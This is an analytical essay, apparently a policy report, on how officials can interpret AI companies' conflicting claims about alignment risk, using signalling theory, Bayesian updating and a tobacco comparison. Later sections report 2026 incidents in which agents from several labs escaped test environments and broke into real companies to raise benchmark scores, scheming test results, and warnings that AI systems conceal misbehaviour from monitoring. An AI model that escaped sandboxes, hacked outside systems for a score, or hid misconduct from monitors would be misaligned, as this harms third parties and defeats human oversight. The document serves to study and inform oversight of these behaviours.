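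Karpf's best argument is about evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that embedded evaluators will either earn that much, with the money coming from people invested in the company, or earn a fifth of it and eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic's draft bill a month later is a good example of the problem, because it let labs pay their own evaluators. Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because in June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models.

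In September, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported Sacks's second argument, that labs that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training since then without any law, despite their fear of losing ground to rivals, so the challenge was fair and they have partly met it. Sacks also objects to any new agency, a "DMV for AI," named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant is cheap, so this shows only that rules and competition can coexist in a business that people can afford to enter.

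### Two replies to the charge

Anthropic's defenders point out that the warnings predate the companies. Altman published his in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on how AI systems go wrong by accident, five years before he helped found Anthropic. Neither man could have invented the worry to protect products he didn't yet have. Their early writing is weaker evidence about what they say now, because a business can influence how loudly someone repeats an old belief and which laws they propose because of it.

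The other reply is that the warnings have hurt Anthropic politically. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make the company block access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as described in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. The measure was temporary, and officials later applied similar controls to OpenAI's models. A second Examiner column, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, noted that Anthropic had spent months lobbying for controls on exports of Nvidia's chips.

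Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company that used warnings purely as a political tactic would probably have adjusted them to suit this administration, as OpenAI did in 2025. The first Washington Examiner column offers a less flattering reading, in which the clumsy intervention leaves the industry wanting a predictable process and Anthropic gets the licensing system it wanted. That may prove true, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have planned on its own products being blocked.

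### Campaign money

The companies and their leaders have also paid to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws. The first opponent it named was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored that state's AI safety bill.

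Meta set up its own committees, putting $20 million into one for California and creating another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections that year. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, treats the company's midterm election spending as one of its "power moves."

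On these figures, opponents of strict rules had nearly ten times as much money as Anthropic gave, though the figures date from early in the campaign and later donations will have changed the ratio. The spending confirms that each company wants the policies it asks for, but the amounts are too small to be good evidence of what anyone believes about alignment. Meta's $65 million is less than a two-thousandth of its planned capital spending for the year, and Anthropic earned $20 million about every three hours in the third quarter. A company could spend that much out of conviction or as a routine business expense.

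### Where interest explains too little

Commercial interest explains Nvidia's message very well. Its customers spend more when they worry less about safety, so one would expect Huang to dismiss those worries. Commercial interest also explains well why Anthropic's draft bill was gentler than the company's essays.

The theory that a company's message suits its business explains Meta less well. If large companies favour regulation because they can absorb the cost, Meta should be asking for it, since its quarterly revenue is almost four times Anthropic's. Zuckerberg did call for new rules for the internet in 2019, and critics suspected that he wanted to burden smaller competitors. Meta may take a different position on AI because it is behind and dislikes anything that might preserve its rivals' lead. But a cap on capability would help it catch up, so the same theory could have explained the opposite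 message. An advertising business doesn't automatically make a company calm about AI either. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, and Hassabis wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown.

Meta's move to closed models allows a better test. If Meta had been playing down the danger to protect open weights, it should have become more willing to admit the danger once it stopped relying on them. It did so to some extent in its April framework, but California's law may have prompted that, and Zuckerberg continued to oppose a joint slowdown.

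Anthropic's record in California is mixed. Lansing writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53, which suggests that it prefers mild regulation. But after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

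Mills was struck by how extreme the risks listed in Anthropic's S-1 were, including the chance that the company's own technology could endanger humanity. Mowshowitz, however, thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down a good deal in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect talk of existential risk to attract investors. That would weaken the explanation that its warnings are advertising, but it would also mean that Anthropic gives investors a milder message than it gives governments.

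Mowshowitz also reports that recursive self-improvement is at the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei has asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The request is easier to understand if he is frightened, or if he thinks Anthropic might lose and would rather everyone slowed down. It would be strange if Anthropic cared only about revenue and expected to win the race.

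### Selection of founders and staff

A rival explanation is that people who already disagreed about AI founded or joined different companies, which now repeat those people's views. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that they thought they could "greatly reduce the risk" across the industry as well as in their own models. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic after complaining about OpenAI's safety culture. This sorting continues at Anthropic, where an engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and called for a pause in development.

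If selection explains the companies' messages, people should keep their views when they change employers. Amodei worried about AI accidents before he had a company to promote, and LeCun has remained a sceptic about existential risk since he left Meta. Altman fits less well, since he reversed his position on licences without changing employers. Selection explains broad beliefs about how dangerous AI is better than commercial interest does, but it can't account for details such as the wording of a draft bill, and interest better explains the choice of policies.

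In practice, a company's business interests are hard to separate from the views of the people it attracts, because those views shape its interests. If a lab employs many researchers who fear AI, it will lose some of them by looking careless, so caution becomes good business even if the chief executive privately doubts the danger. A company whose staff joined to build products for billions of people faces the opposite pressure.

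Selection has also removed from the companies' debate the opinion that nobody can align a very powerful AI. Someone convinced of this would be unlikely to found a company to build one, or to stay in charge of such a company for long. Officials should therefore expect every chief executive they consult to say that alignment is achievable, whether or not it is.

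## What can be learned from biased advisers who disagree

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a different decision. Much of this work concerns cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener cannot verify. An essay about alignment comes close, since a company can publish one at little expense and an official has no access to the models it describes. The theory helps officials interpret such statements. It also identifies the conditions under which a dispute between two companies would reveal the truth, and AI companies meet few of them.

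### One adviser with a known bias

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Applied to AI, it has an adviser who knows how difficult alignment is, on a scale from 0 (trivial) to 1 (impossible), and an official who knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the adviser, the official chooses how strict the rules should be, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the difficulty. The adviser wants it to exceed the difficulty by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, which both know. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen strictness and the strictness they wanted.

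Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the true difficulty is 0.40. If the official believed any number the adviser gave, the adviser would say 0.45 and get exactly the policy it wanted. The official can see this coming and would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would say 0.50, and so on without end. Exact numbers therefore carry no weight. Rough categories still can, because an adviser who names the wrong category moves the policy much further than it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired them, and the theorem stands.)

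One can work out where the intervals begin and end. The official responds to each report by choosing the midpoint of the interval. If the difficulty lies exactly on a boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so the policy it wants, the boundary plus *b*, must be halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest interval has length *L*, then *N* intervals fill the scale when

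*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *L* must be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the others have lengths of 0.33 and 0.53, so the boundaries are near 0.13 and 0.47. If the adviser wants laxer rules than the official does, each interval is instead 4*b* shorter than the one below it, as derived in lecture slides from Columbia University.

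| Message | From an adviser who wants stricter rules | From an adviser who wants laxer rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment is easy" | Difficulty is 0 to 0.13; official chooses 0.07 | Difficulty is 0 to 0.53; official chooses 0.27 |
| "It is moderately hard" | 0.13 to 0.47; official chooses 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.87; official chooses 0.70 |
| "It is very hard" | 0.47 to 1; official chooses 0.73 | 0.87 to 1; official chooses 0.93 |

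An adviser who favours strict rules is tempted to overstate the difficulty, never to understate it. Readers can therefore take "easy" almost literally from such an adviser, while "very hard" could mean anything across more than half the scale. The reverse is true of an adviser who favours lax rules, whose alarm is more precise than their reassurance.

Even three crude messages cut the official's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.13. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is the same as no advice. The official may still learn nothing from a mildly biased adviser, because companies have no reason to make their messages informative if officials ignore them.

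If the official in the example let the adviser write the rules, the error would be exactly 0.05, which is smaller than the error with advice. Wouter Dessein found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that handing over a decision is better than asking for advice when the bias is small enough. This is the best theoretical argument for letting AI companies regulate themselves. But the official would have to know that the bias is small, and someone who knew that much about Meta or Anthropic would have little trouble interpreting their essays.

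Companies can be penalized for some false statements. False claims in Anthropic's S-1, for example, could lead to lawsuits. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) found that advisers still inflate their claims when they are penalized for misrepresenting what they know. An adviser who wants the official to aim high reveals the true value when it is low, but sends the same few extreme messages whenever it is high. The lesson about vague alarm therefore applies even when lying is penalized.

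### Consulting a second adviser

How much an official can learn from a second company depends on that company's bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two informed experts in turn. Consulting both is never worthwhile if they are biased in the same direction, but always worthwhile if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, the decision-maker may even learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other in an extended debate. On this view, an official who has heard from Anthropic would learn more from Meta than from another developer that wants strict rules, and more still from a hearing in which Anthropic and Meta had to answer each other. In 2026 the companies mostly published essays and posts instead.

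The three-message example illustrates why opposing biases help. Suppose one company has a bias of 0.05 towards strict rules, another has the same bias towards lax rules, and each reports as if it were the only adviser. If the first says "very hard" and the second says "easy," the official can conclude from their disagreement that the difficulty is between 0.47 and 0.53.

But companies with biases that small would contradict each other so flatly only once in 15 cases. If each bias is 0.2, each company has only two messages, "easy" and "hard". One company says "easy" only when the difficulty is below 0.10, and the other says "hard" only when it is above 0.90, so they contradict each other in 80% of cases. An official who hears them disagree learns almost nothing. The calculation is rough, since companies that know the official is listening to a rival would adjust what they say. Still, constant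 disagreement like that between Meta and Anthropic is what one would expect from large biases, and officials learn less from it than from the rare disagreements of companies with small biases.

Battaglini (2002) showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that even heavily biased advisers can reveal everything they know if the official has more than one decision to make. Suppose the official must set rules for testing unreleased models and rules for publishing open weights. One adviser wants what the official wants on testing but is biased about weights, and the other is biased only about testing. The official listens to each only on the question where it is unbiased. Neither can influence the decision it would like to distort, so neither gains by lying. This also works when both advisers are biased on both questions, if the official gives each one influence only over a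 combination of the two decisions on which it has nothing to gain by lying.

The construction requires the two biases to point in different directions that are not exact opposites. If one company wanted every rule tightened and the other wanted every rule loosened in the same proportions, neither would be neutral on any question. For this purpose, an official should look for companies that care about different things, which may not be the companies that disagree most.

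Companies can also produce evidence that others can check, such as test results. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered advisers who may withhold facts but cannot forge them. A sufficiently sceptical official then needs only one adviser. A lab whose model behaved honestly in 90% of tests will publish the figure so that nobody assumes 80%, a lab with 80% will publish so that nobody assumes 70%, and so on, until only the worst lab has nothing to gain from publishing. This works only if the official knows what the lab could have published and what it wants people to believe. If two advisers have strongly opposed interests, even a naive official may learn the relevant facts, because any fact that hurts one adviser helps the other, who will bring it up.

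*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that partisans may search harder for evidence than a neutral investigator whose reward depends on the decision. If an investigator finds good evidence for strict rules and equally good evidence against them, the two cancel out, the official leaves things as they are, and the investigator gets no reward. Using a partisan for each side avoids this problem. By this argument, Anthropic and Meta each wanting to win is not a disadvantage, as long as both look for evidence. But Zuckerberg has offered no technical evidence for his optimism, so officials have heard his side without most of its evidence.

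The most optimistic result is in Ravindran and Cui (2020), *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. In their model, advisers choose which experiments to run for the decision-maker, and any information that helps one adviser hurts the other equally. Under most preferences of this kind, the decision-maker learns the truth in every equilibrium. When there are only two possibilities, such as "alignment is hard" and "alignment is easy," this happens as long as at least one adviser cares at all about what the decision-maker learns.

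### Where AI companies depart from the assumptions

In most of these models, the advisers know the answer, but nobody at Meta or Anthropic knows how hard it will be to align systems that don't exist yet. Advisers who don't know the answer can disagree without being biased. If two honest experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they will contradict each other 42% of the time. An official therefore can't infer from disagreement alone that one of them is lying.

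The official also has to know the direction of each company's bias. Business interests are a poor guide to it, since the same theory of Meta's interests could have predicted the opposite message. An official who gets the direction wrong will be misled by the lesson from the three messages, and will take the vague message literally and discount the precise one.

Each AI company's bias also probably changes with how hard alignment is. Anthropic may want stricter rules than the typical official when alignment is moderately hard. But if alignment were impossible, the official would want to ban the most powerful systems, and a ban would destroy Anthropic's business along with everyone else's. So when alignment is close to impossible, every company probably wants laxer rules than the official does. Because the companies would then be biased in the same direction, Krishna and Morgan's result suggests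 that consulting several of them would add nothing.

Meta and Anthropic both need customers and data centres, and evidence that nobody can align a superintelligence would hurt them both, so their contest is not zero-sum. When they disagree in public, an official learns something about the matters on which their interests differ. Where their interests coincide, neither has a motive to contradict the other, so their agreement deserves more suspicion than it usually gets.

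Finally, an adviser can only disclose facts it has. Most of the relevant evidence concerns a company's own unreleased models, and its rivals can't see it. Meta would presumably publish an embarrassing result about Claude if it had one, but Anthropic has the transcripts. The official also can't safely assume the worst about a silent company, because the company may not have run the test. Governments could rule out that explanation by requiring every developer to run the same tests, and silence would then mean that the company is hiding a result.

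### Updating on a warning and a dismissal

Even when disagreement doesn't reveal the truth, each statement may still slightly shift the odds that a hypothesis is true. These odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, gives the new odds, which can then be converted back into a probability.

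Suppose an official starts with a probability of 0.30 that alignment is hard, or odds of 3 to 7. A company known for issuing warnings then issues another. The official thinks the company would do so 90% of the time if alignment were hard and 60% of the time if it were easy, since the company has other reasons to warn. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the official's probability rises to 0.39.

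Then a company known for its calm dismisses the danger. The official thinks it would do this 70% of the time if alignment were hard and 90% of the time if it were easy, a ratio of 0.78, so the probability that alignment is hard falls to 0.33. After two confident and contradictory statements, the official's estimate is close to where it began. This is the right result, because both companies would probably have said the same things whether alignment was hard or easy.

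Later the calm company admits that its own agent deceived the people supervising it, and that its engineers have not been able to train this behavior out. Given everything the company has said so far, the official would have put the chance of such an admission at 30% if alignment were hard and 5% if it were easy. The ratio is 6, so the official's probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.33 to 0.75.

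| Statement | Likelihood ratio | Probability that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.30 |
| Warning from the company known for warnings | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Dismissal from the company known for calm | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Admission by the calm company | 6 | 0.75 |

These percentages are invented, and an official would have to estimate real ones from each company's record. The ratio between them determines how much a statement should change the official's probability, and it can be close to 1 even for a very emphatic statement. If the official decided that the first company would warn 85% of the time even if alignment were easy, its warning would raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.31.

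If the company known for warnings had not issued one in the same example, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the probability would have dropped from 0.30 to about 0.10. Its silence would have changed the official's estimate much more than its warning did, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

An easy mistake is to multiply the ratios of statements that rest on the same evidence. Suppose five people each issue a warning with a ratio of 1.5. If the warnings were independent, they would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.76, slightly more than the admission did. But if all five are reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, the official has heard about one piece of evidence five times. The official should ask how much more likely the second warning is if alignment is hard, given the first. If the second speaker would have repeated the first whether or not alignment is hard, the ratio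 is 1 and the probability stays at 0.39, where it stood after the first warning.

Statements about AI risk from different labs are often not independent. The heads of the leading labs read one another's essays, and their researchers move between companies and often share teachers and friends. Reassurances can overlap too. If several executives are calm because ordinary use of chatbots has not caused a catastrophe, their agreement should count as one observation.

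### Admissions against interest

American courts apply the same idea to hearsay. They normally exclude it, but when a witness is unavailable they may admit an earlier statement by that witness if it was so contrary to the witness's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The political scientist Randall Calvert made a related argument in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He argued that a leader may sensibly prefer an adviser with a known leaning to a neutral one, because when the adviser recommends something against that leaning, the case for it must be strong.

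An admission counts for this much only if making it harms the company, and it is often unclear whether the AI companies' admissions do. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications was embarrassing but supported its case for regulation, and Meta added loss of control to its framework when California law required it to publish one. Both companies had a reason to make the statement besides its being true, so the ratio should be well below 6.

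Companies can also admit to things that have little to do with the difficulty of alignment. An agent may escape a test because someone configured the test badly, and a careless company would have such accidents even if alignment were easy. If the official in the example gave the calm company's admission a 15% chance in an easy world instead of 5%, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise only to 0.50. An admission that engineers tried and failed to fix a fault is stronger evidence that alignment is hard than an admission that the fault occurred.

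Amodei's statement that it is possible to build AI safely is weak evidence, even though it seems to run against Anthropic's case for strict rules, because the head of any AI company would say the same. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic said that a rule it had asked for was no longer necessary because the alignment problem it addressed had turned out to be easy.

### What people do with conflicting advice

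*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested Battaglini's theory on 249 students at New York University. In each round, a computer picked a point on each of two circles, giving 129,600 possible pairs. Two students, the advisers, saw the points and each sent a recommendation to a third, who had not seen them and had to choose a pair. The third student earned $20 for choosing the exact pair and less for missing it, down to $5. The advisers earned most if the choice was off by about 60 degrees in total, and everyone knew which direction each adviser preferred.

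Vespa and Wilson scored the students' choices from 0% (no better than ignoring the advice) to 100% (exactly right). In the simplest version, each adviser was unbiased on one circle and biased on the other. The students could follow the unbiased adviser on each circle, and they averaged 77% in the last five rounds. About a quarter of their choices were exactly right. In another version, the advisers were biased in opposite directions on one circle and in the same direction on the other. The students could in theory still have worked out the truth, but their average fell to 39%. The average was 56% in an intermediate version. In these two versions together, only one choice in 665 was exactly right.

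The advisers mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own interests, much as the theory predicts. The students who had to choose were fairly shrewd about each circle on its own. When the advisers exaggerated in opposite directions, most students gave more weight to the less biased one, though a small minority averaged the two recommendations. But they did not use what they learned on one circle to interpret the other. The gap between two opposed recommendations shows how much the advisers are exaggerating in total, and therefore how much to subtract where both exaggerate in the same direction. In the hardest version, a student who made full use of this information would have scored 72%.

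Officials can apply the same idea. Companies' claims about alignment are hard to check, but companies also forecast what their models will be able to do in six or twelve months, and anyone can check those forecasts later. A company that regularly overestimates its models' future capabilities may also be exaggerating the danger, if the same motive drives both. Officials would still be worse off than the students in most respects, because the students' advisers knew the truth and the computer displayed the advisers' biases.

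Conflicting advice can also distort people's impression of what experts in general believe. In Koehler (2016), *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, about 400 Americans recruited online each read one statement about economic policy and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the four statements, including one on a carbon tax (93% agreed and 2% disagreed), and split on the other two, including one on the minimum wage (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants saw only the percentages. The others also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

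The comments made the near-unanimous panels seem more divided, even though the exact percentages were on the same screen, and made participants less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the panel was split. The effects were modest. In three similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was largest when Koehler had participants rate each comment, which made them pay attention to it. Two chief executives arguing on television hold people's attention much better than a column of percentages. A later experiment on climate change suggests a partial remedy. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change after seeing a statement that emphasised the expert consensus.

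With AI, it is less clear that giving both sides equal weight is misleading. An official who hears Amodei and Zuckerberg in the same week may conclude that researchers are evenly divided, and that conclusion could be about right, too alarmed or too calm. Neither man was picked at random from the people who study alignment, so the official needs to know how many of those people hold each view before deciding how much weight to give it.

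### The tobacco comparison

Critics of technology companies often compare them to the tobacco industry, the best-documented case of companies misleading the public about a danger. In December 1953, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a joint response. A few weeks later, they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, denying that there was proof of the link and promising to pay for research. An executive at Brown & Williamson explained the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the risks of smoking.

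The cigarette makers had the same interest, and they all denied the danger. Their agreement was not evidence either way, because they would have denied it whether or not cigarettes caused cancer (a likelihood ratio of 1). AI companies have different interests and contradict one another, and some of those with the most advanced models give some of the loudest warnings. No cigarette maker in 1954 asked Congress to limit how fast the industry could develop stronger cigarettes. The AI companies' statements may have other faults, but there is no sign that the companies have jointly manufactured doubt about the danger.

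In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major tobacco companies, broke with the others and acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. The admission was against its interest, though it was part of a settlement that protected Liggett from lawsuits by the states. Scientists learned nothing new from it, because the Surgeon General had reached the same conclusion about lung cancer more than 30 years earlier.

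Scientists did not need Liggett, because they could study smoking without the industry's help. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published the link between smoking and lung cancer after asking hospital patients with and without the disease how much they smoked. Nobody outside the AI companies can run an equivalent study of an unreleased model. In this respect officials are worse off than they were with tobacco, even though AI companies are more forthcoming than tobacco companies were.

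Doubt can also delay action when nobody set out to create it. The cigarette makers had to pay for research and publicity to make the science look unsettled. If Koehler's results carry over to AI, two companies that sincerely disagree could create the same impression for free, and a government that waits for them to agree would give Meta the result it prefers.

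## What tests, incidents and surveys show about the dispute

Researchers need a developer's consent to examine its unreleased AI models, and often have to accept the developer's terms. So even evidence from outside the companies' essays is less independent than an official would like, though there was much more of it by late 2026 than a year earlier.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

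In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Meta did not take part. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI's half covered four kinds of behaviour:

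| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Best of all the models | o3 slightly behind, the others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards | Weaker overall | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Not making up facts | Refused as many as 70% of questions, and were often wrong when they did answer | o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
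| Scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 worse, especially when it reasoned first | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It rated o3 the most robust and found the other three models more willing to help with misuse. Each company had a commercial reason to make its rival look bad, yet each reported that the rival did something well, which makes the results more believable. Scheming scores varied as much among each company's own models as between the two companies, so knowing which company trained a model would hardly have helped predict how it behaved.

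The exercise was too limited to settle much about alignment. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because the tests put models in deliberately difficult situations and each company knew its own models better than its rival's. For one test, people had searched for prompts that fooled particular models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to the others, so Claude may have had weaknesses that those prompts did not reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI also both warn about AI, so the exchange lacked the opposed interests that make a second opinion useful.

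The joint testing was also hard to repeat. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, though both companies said the revocation was unrelated to the tests. Some time before the break-ins of summer 2026, the two came close to another agreement to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

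### A test that included Meta

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran an exercise with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works something out). The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

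METR assessed whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

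METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies, such as whether Meta's agents were safer than Anthropic's, though an official would want to know this. It depends on good relations with the companies, and one reader commented that it needs the relationship more than they need the evaluation. METR was open about the compromises this involved. A company could have withdrawn at any point without the public finding out. METR also contested few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to its conclusions.

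The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, and moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. But the institute campaigns on AI risk, and the index grades companies' practices more than their models' behaviour. One of the six areas is information sharing and public messaging, so a company can raise its grade by expressing concern about AI risk. This makes the index a poor way to check whether that concern is justified.

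### Break-ins at four companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. Axios reported that they broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first of four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done the same to another company. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's models had also entered real companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

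Similar behaviour appeared within about two months at companies that describe the danger very differently. Officials can rule out the idea that labs with an interest in regulation invented the problem, because the victims were real companies and Meta had good reason to wish its own case had not happened. Nor is a lab's tone a reliable guide to how its models behave, since models from both Anthropic, which warns about the danger, and Meta, which is calmer about it, got into other people's computers.

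The incidents differed more than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that staff had locked. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, then connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. Even so, attacking a real target after being told it is simulated is less alarming than breaking out of a locked environment to find one.

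The four companies' results are also not independent evidence, because frontier developers train their models in similar ways, rewarding them for completing tasks, and test them on similar exercises. If that kind of training makes models reckless, one cause produced all four results. The run of disclosures in one summer also doesn't show that the behaviour began then. One of Anthropic's cases dates from January, and OpenAI's announcement gave every lab a reason to search its records.

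The incidents fit two opposite forecasts about stronger models. LeCun and Zuckerberg expect flaws to appear while people can still survive and correct them, and in these incidents they appeared in tests, did little damage and gave engineers something to fix. Amodei expects a more capable model with the same motives to do far more harm. The leaders who were alarmed wanted time for different purposes. Altman, who said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society could strengthen its defenses against the new capabilities. Amodei wants to use much of the time for alignment research.

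An official choosing between the forecasts would need to know whether misbehaviour becomes rarer as models get stronger. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious cases, or one in every 120 million. In most of those transcripts, though, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate would divide the number of break-ins by the number of opportunities, using the same definition at every company.

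Even a falling rate would be ambiguous, because models might be hiding more of their break-ins. If monitoring catches 90% of break-ins by a model that doesn't try to hide them and 10% of those by a model that does, ten break-ins by each would show up as nine for the first and one for the second. The more dangerous model would then have the better record. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. But on 6 October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any critical part of their security. METR staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, and one of them did the same at OpenAI later in the year with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

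### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than it has any other company, and has disagreed with it several times. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

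In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also saw a less definite private version, which put the central estimate of the speedup just below two but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

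The public report therefore understated the acceleration, whereas a company that exaggerates danger to win regulation would be expected to overstate it. But Anthropic had a reason to report a figure below two, because its scaling policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. A company may thus be biased towards alarm in an essay to governments and away from it in a report that could trigger its own obligations. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

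METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks studying benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures, and interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees, but did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear right answers. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

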